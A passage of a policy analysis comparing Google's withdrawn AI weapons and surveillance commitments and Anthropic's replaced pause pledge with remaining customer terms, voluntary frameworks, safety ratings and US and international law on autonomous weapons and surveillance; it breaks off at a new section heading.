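Google's post *Responsible AI* argues that AI has grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. It adds that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies have since published frameworks for developing AI safely. Its last reason is that countries are competing for leadership in AI. It says that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other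 things, "supports national security".

The point about general-purpose technology is true, but it isn't an argument against the weapons item, which applied only to technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people. Google could have kept that item and still sold general-purpose models to everyone. The common frameworks are more relevant because they could, at least in principle, replace a dropped commitment. Google says it uses the framework from NIST, the US standards agency, for its own reporting. That framework is a voluntary method for managing risk, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

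The argument about democracies is the most serious of the three. Many thoughtful people believe that if authoritarian states are going to have AI weapons, a company that refuses to help democracies build them may make the world worse. That is a reason to think the refusal was a mistake, but it has no bearing on whether another rule now serves the same purpose. Google also left the argument out of its principles, which don't mention democracies or limit which governments may be customers.

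Hassabis and Manyika don't mention the refusals they were removing. When AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post on the principles that didn't mention the old promises. Google's coverage claim was weaker than OpenAI's claim about persuasion, because Google never wrote that weapons are now "handled" somewhere else. It offered two assurances instead. The first was that its work would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That wording is firmer than "align with" but appears only in the post. The second was that Google still has product policies and terms of use with "prohibitions like illegal use of our services".

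The post also keeps part of the 2018 text that the new principles omit. In 2018 Google promised to consider four factors when it judged likely uses: how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google will consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology. They left out scale and closeness to harmful use. They didn't explain how the answer would affect a decision, though presumably custom work gets more scrutiny.

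### What Google forbids its customers

Google's assurance about product policies is easy to check, because the policies are public.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers its chatbots and other generative tools, has no item on weapons. It bars users from generating or distributing content that facilitates illegal activity or violence, and the violence clause, read literally, would rule out much ordinary military work. Its surveillance rule is stricter than the one Google set for itself in 2018, because it forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent and makes no reference to international norms. But Google reserves the right to make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and a government that wants to monitor suspects could claim such a benefit.

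Google's cloud acceptable use policy applies to businesses and governments that rent its computing services, including its AI models. The version in force when the principles changed (Google, 2023) had no specific item on weapons or surveillance. It barred customers from promoting "illegal activity" and gave violence that can cause death or injury as an example, so the clause doesn't obviously cover lawful violence. It also barred customers from using the services for an "invasive" purpose, but Google did not define the word, so it is unclear whether it covered any surveillance.

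The closest match to the old weapons item is in Google's standard contract for cloud customers, which Google didn't name in its post. The contract forbids customers to use Google's services for "High Risk Activities", defined as activities in which the use or failure of a service could reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury or damage. It lists weaponry as an example and makes no exception for lawful weapons. As worded, this restriction is about as broad as the refusal that Google deleted, and people who say that Google now has no rule on weapons have overlooked it.

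It is a different sort of rule, though. The other examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support, which suggests that Google was worried about liability if its servers failed at a critical moment. The restriction also binds only customers, so Google could build a targeting system itself without breaching the contract.

Google's standard contract does not apply to customers who have signed a separate offline agreement with the company, as a defence ministry probably would. The terms for US government buyers also vary. In a version that Google (2019) supplied through a reseller, the list of restrictions bans material subject to US arms-export rules but omits High Risk Activities. A later government version includes both. Finding out whether a particular ministry may use Google's cloud for weapons therefore requires seeing that ministry's contract.

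When a customer on the standard contract breaks the High Risk restriction, Google can suspend the service immediately. If the customer breaks the acceptable use policy, Google asks for a correction and can suspend the service after 24 hours. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of a breach or suspension, because neither party may publicise the customer's use of the services without the other's written consent, apart from a few permitted statements. The contract gives no rights to third parties, so someone injured by a customer could not use it against Google. Google can also change the terms, usually with 30 days' notice.

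None of these rules was new in February 2025. The restriction on High Risk Activities was already in Google's (2020) terms. The generative AI policy dates from December 2024, and Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that even that revision introduced no new policies. In Google's public log of changes to its cloud terms, the entries closest in date to the change in principles concern a new contracting company in Mexico and the countries where customers can use a networking product. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would "continue" to have these prohibitions, which is accurate. Google had separate limits on itself and on its customers, and it removed most of the limits on itself.

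### Complaints about the wording and complaints about the motive

Five human rights or digital rights organisations criticised the change soon after it was made. Some of their complaints were about the wording, and only those are relevant to whether the replacement is as strong as the original.

The closest reading of the change, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), calls the new mention of human rights "almost meaningless". It accepts that the change may look cosmetic but argues that it is a significant erosion, because Google had explicitly refused to deploy technologies with an unlawful purpose. It also asks Google to detail the safeguards that would keep it within human rights and humanitarian principles. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that Google promises to "align with" human rights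 without explaining how. Both criticisms of the text are right, though "almost meaningless" goes a little too far. Shareholders and journalists can ask Google about its promise of due diligence, but Google has given them little to measure it against.

Some critics overstated the old commitment. Human Rights Watch wrote that Google had ruled out AI with surveillance as its primary purpose, and Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) describes a prohibition on surveillance tools in general. Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms. EPIC's description, "certain surveillance systems", is more accurate. Amnesty also lists products that Google could now sell, including systems for mass surveillance and software that generates targets. The target software is a good example of what the new text permits. Mass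 surveillance is a weaker example because Google would still have to reconcile it with the international-law wording, though it is unclear how much that wording constrains the company.

EPIC called the new principles vague and urged Google to put preventing harm before profit. It also noted that the change came shortly after President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, listed the four removed items, though it too left out that the surveillance item covered only surveillance violating international norms. EFF argued more bluntly that Google wanted a share of the money going to defence and surveillance contractors.

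These claims about motive may be true. Google's post mentions national security and global competition, so nobody disputes that it wanted to work more closely with governments. But the critics offered no internal evidence about money and relied on the timing and the size of the market. EFF also remarked that the extra revenue would be small for a company worth over $2 trillion, which makes greed a slightly less convincing explanation. Motive can't settle whether other policies or law still cover the old commitment, because a company could delete a redundant rule out of greed or an essential one out of a sincere wish to defend democracies.

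The old principles may not have restrained Google very much, which weakens the critics' case. Human Rights Watch concedes that it isn't clear how far Google followed them. EFF points to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google held while the refusals were still in force. If Google was already reading the principles loosely, dropping them changed less than the critics assume. But the written refusals gave critics a standard to hold Google to, and EFF's complaint about Nimbus depends partly on that standard.

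### Changes since February 2025

Google doesn't seem to have changed its principles since February 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, found the 2025 wording on human rights in its copy of 24 September 2026 and recorded no change at its last successful check, on 21 October. Google (2026) wrote in a progress report that its work is still guided by the principles "which we updated last year".

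The rules for customers have changed more, mostly by becoming stricter. ConductAtlas reports that in June 2026 Google added weaponry to the definition of High Risk Activities in its terms for Google Maps Platform, its mapping service for developers. It also reports that in October 2026 Google extended the cloud restrictions to "AI Agents", so customers may not use an agent for high-risk activities either.

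The cloud acceptable use policy now has a clause on weapons too. The clause was not in the February version (Google, 2026) and applies only to Google Maps Platform. It forbids customers to assist in the use of weapons where that use would, or probably would, violate the law. This is narrower than the High Risk restriction in the same service's terms, which has no exception for lawful weapons. A company that sold mapping software for lawful artillery would therefore comply with the clause but breach the service's terms.

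## Comparing the texts: Anthropic's pause pledge and the framework that superseded it

Anthropic's pledge could have cost the company more than Google's refusals cost Google, because it could have required Anthropic to stop training and selling its best models until its safeguards caught up. Anthropic made the pledge in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

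### The pledge up to version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition to contain the pledge. In it, the company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic listed dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with a basic science degree to make biological weapons, and matched each with a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Level 3 was meant to stop misuse and theft of the model by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Level 4 was meant to stop theft by states, but Anthropic never worked out the details.

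Anthropic had to show that each new model was well below the thresholds or act as though the model had crossed one. If the level 3 safeguards weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these last steps rarely.

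A footnote contained an exception to the pledge. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 exception was much narrower, covering only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version, so the pledge was already weaker than its reputation suggested when the company dropped it.

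Anthropic credits the pledge with pushing the company to build classifiers that filter out dangerous chemical and biological content, and to put the level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025. The pledge seems to have given the company a deadline for safeguards more than it slowed development.

### What binds Anthropic under version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. One recommendation is that a developer whose model could help create weapons capable of causing harm worse than past catastrophes should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause such harm. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

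The Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's published list of its own safety goals, isn't binding either. Anthropic called them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will grade itself. They include unconventional projects to protect models from the best-resourced attackers, central records of AI development that the company can search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and proposals for regulation that tightens as risks grow. Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal to meet, but the company did report on it and set more detailed goals in its place.

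The firm commitments are more modest, and all of them existed before. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as level 3 for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It will also keep an official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

The new framework's main addition is a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries of its tests and safeguards when it deployed a model. A Risk Report covers all its public models together, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose any departures from the practices described in the previous report. If its case for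 going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the responsible officer made the decision and then informed the board and the Trust.

Outside review is a smaller gain than it first appears. Anthropic says it will work towards regular public review, but it has to commission one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and also omits so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officials, its board or the Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. No review is therefore required for a complete report on a very dangerous model, or for a heavily redacted report on a less capable one. When a review is compulsory, the terms are good: reviewers must have no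 financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly unredacted report, and they may publish their criticism. But they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, so their main power is to embarrass the company.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The new framework still commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two cases, both limited to highly capable models. The first is when the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match their level of safety before it continues.

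Neither promise covers a race in which several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. Anthropic said it was preparing for that situation, which seems more likely than the other two.

The two versions also treat uncertainty differently. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards, and Anthropic had to justify doing less. Version 3.0 requires a delay only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. This is a serious limitation because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

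The definition of "highly capable" limits the promises further, because it covers only models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic said it would for now test this only for AI research, with a threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help a well-funded team design a pathogen worse than COVID-19, but the model is no better than its rivals at AI research. Under version 2.2, the model would probably have crossed a threshold for which Anthropic expected to need level 4 safeguards. Anthropic would have had to define and meet those safeguards before releasing the model, unless it used the escape clause or rewrote the policy.

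Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have to extend its level 3 protections to more uses of the model and share advice on detecting such threats with policymakers. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry adopt stronger security against states. Neither promise to delay would apply, because the model isn't highly capable in the required sense. Anthropic could release the model, and its next Risk Report would have to discuss whether the company was meeting the recommended standard.

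A defender could argue that level 4 was undefined, so Anthropic could have defined it as whatever it was already doing. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. This is to its credit, although it also suggests that the old pledge was about to become burdensome.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
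|---|---|---|
| Same conduct? | Training and deploying models beyond a danger threshold | Reporting on risk, pursuing safety goals and keeping existing safeguards, with delay in two situations |
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When does it act? | During training and before deployment | Every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
| What follows a breach? | Internal investigation and correction | The same; for a missed goal, an account in the next Risk Report |
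| Who can see? | The public, through summaries | The public, through fuller reports with redactions, and outside reviewers in narrow cases |
| Who can change it? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

Unlike the rules for users that OpenAI and Google pointed to, Anthropic's replacement binds the developer itself. It also gives outsiders more information than the old policy did. It is weaker in the first and third rows, where a duty to stop became mostly a duty to explain.

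### Whether Anthropic claimed the risk was still covered

Anthropic claimed coverage for only some of the pledge's purposes. It wrote that the roadmap would provide the same kind of "forcing function", or pressure on the company to finish difficult safety work, as the old policy had, and that version 3.0 "amplifies what worked". The claim is plausible for motivating staff and informing the public, but Anthropic never claimed that the roadmap or the reports would stop a dangerous model.

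It didn't claim that the law would do so either. Anthropic says it meets the requirements in California, New York and the EU through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and that those laws require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Its coverage claim for harms short of catastrophe was already in version 2.2 and did not change in 2026.

Anthropic allows that the risk may not be covered. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. So Anthropic could publicly report that the danger from the industry's models is high and continue developing its own. OpenAI and Google made no comparable commitment to acknowledge a gap.

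Anthropic mostly explained the change by saying that the pledge no longer helped, partly because the company's tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, so the old rule worked inside the company. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that didn't happen.

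Another reason was that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

The reason that attracted the most attention was competition. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN report by Duffy and Eadicicco, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the change and a Pentagon ultimatum that same week over Anthropic's limits on military use. According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as more flexible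 than "tying to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he couldn't follow the sirens.

The image of Odysseus tied to the mast illustrates the critics' point well. The rope was useful because he couldn't untie it when he wanted to. But Anthropic's pledge already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival pulled ahead. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic wanted that exception, but it doesn't fully explain why the exception became the general policy.

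Williams and Freund give the best answer to this objection. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. Pausing would have meant falling behind. Using the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They add that costly safeguards at each threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. They prefer the open change, and their view of version 3.0 improved as they studied it.

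They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies deployment won't get the same reaction. This is a good reply to Kaplan, because a pause can be useful even if rivals carry on. But they are less worried than other critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

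They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Duffy and Eadicicco report that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own reasoning calls for.

### Changes after version 3.0

Within six weeks, Anthropic answered one complaint by clarifying in version 3.1, of April 2026, that it remained free to pause whether or not the policy required it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations. This sentence has some value because staff and journalists can quote it back at the company, but it does not restore the pledge, since every company is free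 to consider pausing.

Version 3.2 made a more substantial improvement. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, although the review may be private. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public report. Internal access has narrowed, however. Anthropic must now give fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, who receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth as its reasons for the change.

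Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The threshold defines a highly capable model, and so determines when outside review is compulsory and when either promise to delay can apply. As of July, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test would not be met if AI made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That may well be true, and there is no sign that it moved the threshold to avoid a duty, but the company both sets the threshold and judges whether it has been crossed.

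### The verdict of the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's decision in the context of the industry. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

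| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own, and that some cited their competitors' behaviour. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change made in version 3.0. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to that recommendation. Version 3.4, which took effect the month the Index appeared, kept the conditional promises.

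The finding supports Williams and Freund's concern that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own commitments, but doesn't show that Anthropic caused them to do so. "Weakened or voided" also covers quite different cases, and "weakened" is the fairer word for Anthropic because its old pledge had an exception and its new policy keeps two conditional promises.

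The written finding is more informative about the pledge than the grades are. Anthropic has the best grade for safety frameworks even though the panel objected to the main change to its framework, and its overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much dropping the pledge affected Anthropic's grades or whether the reviewers disagreed. Letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the boundary, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Some indicators reward companies for taking the reviewers' side in a debate, for example by endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, or for answering the institute's own survey. Readers can reasonably treat the Index as the considered opinion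 of seven well-informed people, several of whom are known for warning about these risks.

The Index also records that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together under verifiable terms. This condition fits Anthropic's argument about competition. The institute objects that the companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

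### The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, Anthropic and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for safety before release. Anthropic removed these commitments from its website in March 2025 but said that it still held to them. Version 2.2 of its policy, published two months later, supports that statement because it says that the policy helps to satisfy the 2023 commitments. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. Anthropic may have left it out only because it rewrote the whole document, but outsiders now have one less text to hold the company to.

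In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. No signatory seems to have offered it in place of an earlier pledge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can't have had it in mind as a replacement when they dropped their pledges, because the most recent of those changes came seven months before it. A company that cited the accord now would have a better answer than before on outside scrutiny, if the auditors turn out to be independent, but it would still have to say when it would stop development.

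## Legal analysis: what the law forbids on weapons and surveillance

Google cited international law and human rights when it dropped its restrictions on weapons and surveillance work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also invoked the law, telling his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If the law is the limit that remains after a company drops a restriction, it matters whom the law binds and how much it forbids.

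### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law binds states and the armed groups that take part in a conflict, and human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. A company can't join the Geneva Conventions, and the International Criminal Court can try only individuals. These rules therefore apply to companies indirectly.

A state can write a treaty's rules into its own statutes. The US War Crimes Act of 1996, for example, lets prosecutors charge individuals, including a company's employees. People who help others commit war crimes can also be guilty of complicity. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, after prosecutors argued that he knew what the gas was for. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is more than knowledge.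 An executive who sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry will rarely meet either standard. If the army's conduct is lawful, the company cannot be guilty of complicity.

Civil lawsuits are also difficult. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), the US Supreme Court rejected claims that American companies had aided child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, because general corporate decisions made in the US weren't enough to bring the case under American law.

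The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do address companies directly. They call on every company to avoid contributing to abuses, to try to prevent abuses linked to its products, and to check for such risks through due diligence. They also say that companies should respect the standards of humanitarian law in wartime. Human Rights Watch invoked the principles against Google, but the principles create no new legal obligations, and no court enforces them.

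### The rules for weapons

The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target. The US never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

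Suppose a model examines drone footage and marks a truck as carrying ammunition. Before firing, the commander has to decide whether she has good reason to believe this and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. She would have to do the same if a soldier with binoculars had spotted the truck. No treaty sets a minimum accuracy for the model, so lawyers could disagree about whether she may rely on one that is right nine times in ten. These rules do not stop a company from building such a model.

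Additional Protocol I also requires states to review each new weapon before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails if, for example, soldiers can't direct it at a specific military target. The US carries out such reviews under its own policy. But each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. It may also decide that software which only recommends targets isn't a weapon and needs no review. Speed is another concern. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Shooting down drones is easier to justify legally than attacking people, but 10 days leaves little time to study how a complex system fails.

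Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that their legality depends on how they perform and where commanders use them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that current AI models, which are complex and unreliable, can meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Both views can be right, since a particular system may be too unreliable to use lawfully even if the law doesn't ban the whole class. Google's old commitment ruled out even lawful weapons.

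### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could come closer to doing what the old pledges did. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts incendiary weapons, among others.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommending whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. *Geneva talks on autonomous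 weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), by Ziegler, a professor of international law, is closer to the Red Cross's view.

Ziegler's title seems fair. Around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The Convention works by consensus, so one opponent can block a decision, and the same opponents will still be able to do so when the experts finish in 2028.

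Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left the Convention's process in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty in 1997. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them wouldn't bind the US government, the most important customer for American AI companies.

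Even the Red Cross's proposal would leave out much of what Google once refused to do. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict others. A company could still build software that finds targets for a human to approve.

### US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on.

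The directive allows such weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. It requires the Pentagon to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that this phrase lacks a clear definition. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area and time in which a weapon may search for targets, without approving each shot. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who use the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties and the rules of engagement.

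Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, unless it falls under an exemption. One exemption covers human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the year's revision hadn't changed the approval requirements.

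Outsiders can't tell how demanding these reviews are. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the policy was meant to let the department field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them, but wouldn't discuss reviews of any particular weapon. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

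On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by late November.

Other Pentagon policies have already changed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine anticipates moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and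 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the directive doesn't require the department to continue.

Congress could pass stricter rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, keep records of how they selected targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The bill would also make the senior review legally required and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In some respects these rules would do more than a company's refusal to build weapons, because they would apply to every supplier. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November,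 Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### The right to privacy and US surveillance law

International law on surveillance is broader than the law on weapons, at least on paper. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 1988 that interference authorised by statute can still be arbitrary, because it must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

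The treaty is hard to enforce against the US government. When the US ratified it in 1992, the Senate declared that its main provisions were not "self-executing", so people can't rely on them alone to sue in American courts. The government has also long argued that the treaty doesn't protect people outside US territory.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It generally doesn't limit what private companies collect. Courts long held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records, holding that police normally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of them from a phone company. The Court called its decision narrow and said it wasn't considering collection for foreign affairs or national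 security.

Foreign intelligence has its own rules. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, agencies that wiretap someone inside the US to gather foreign intelligence generally need an order from a special court. A 2008 amendment, Section 702, let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies without individual warrants, which also captures messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the remaining intelligence work, especially abroad. It allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend the order without Congress.

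Agencies can also buy data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records to advertisers and governments. A 1986 privacy law stops phone companies from simply handing customer records to the government, but it doesn't generally cover data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data. Orin Kerr, a prominent Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that the government can ordinarily buy records that a company is free to sell. Matthew Tokson argued in *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) that the Amendment should apply to such purchases. The Supreme Court doesn't seem to have settled the question. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order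 to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

Trump's 2026 memorandum doesn't fill this gap. It says national security agencies must not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but omits the treaty's word "arbitrary". It also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of claiming to support privacy and constitutional rights without acting to protect them. The memorandum requires agencies to respect existing privacy law, but that law is least clear about purchased data.

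### An agency buys location records

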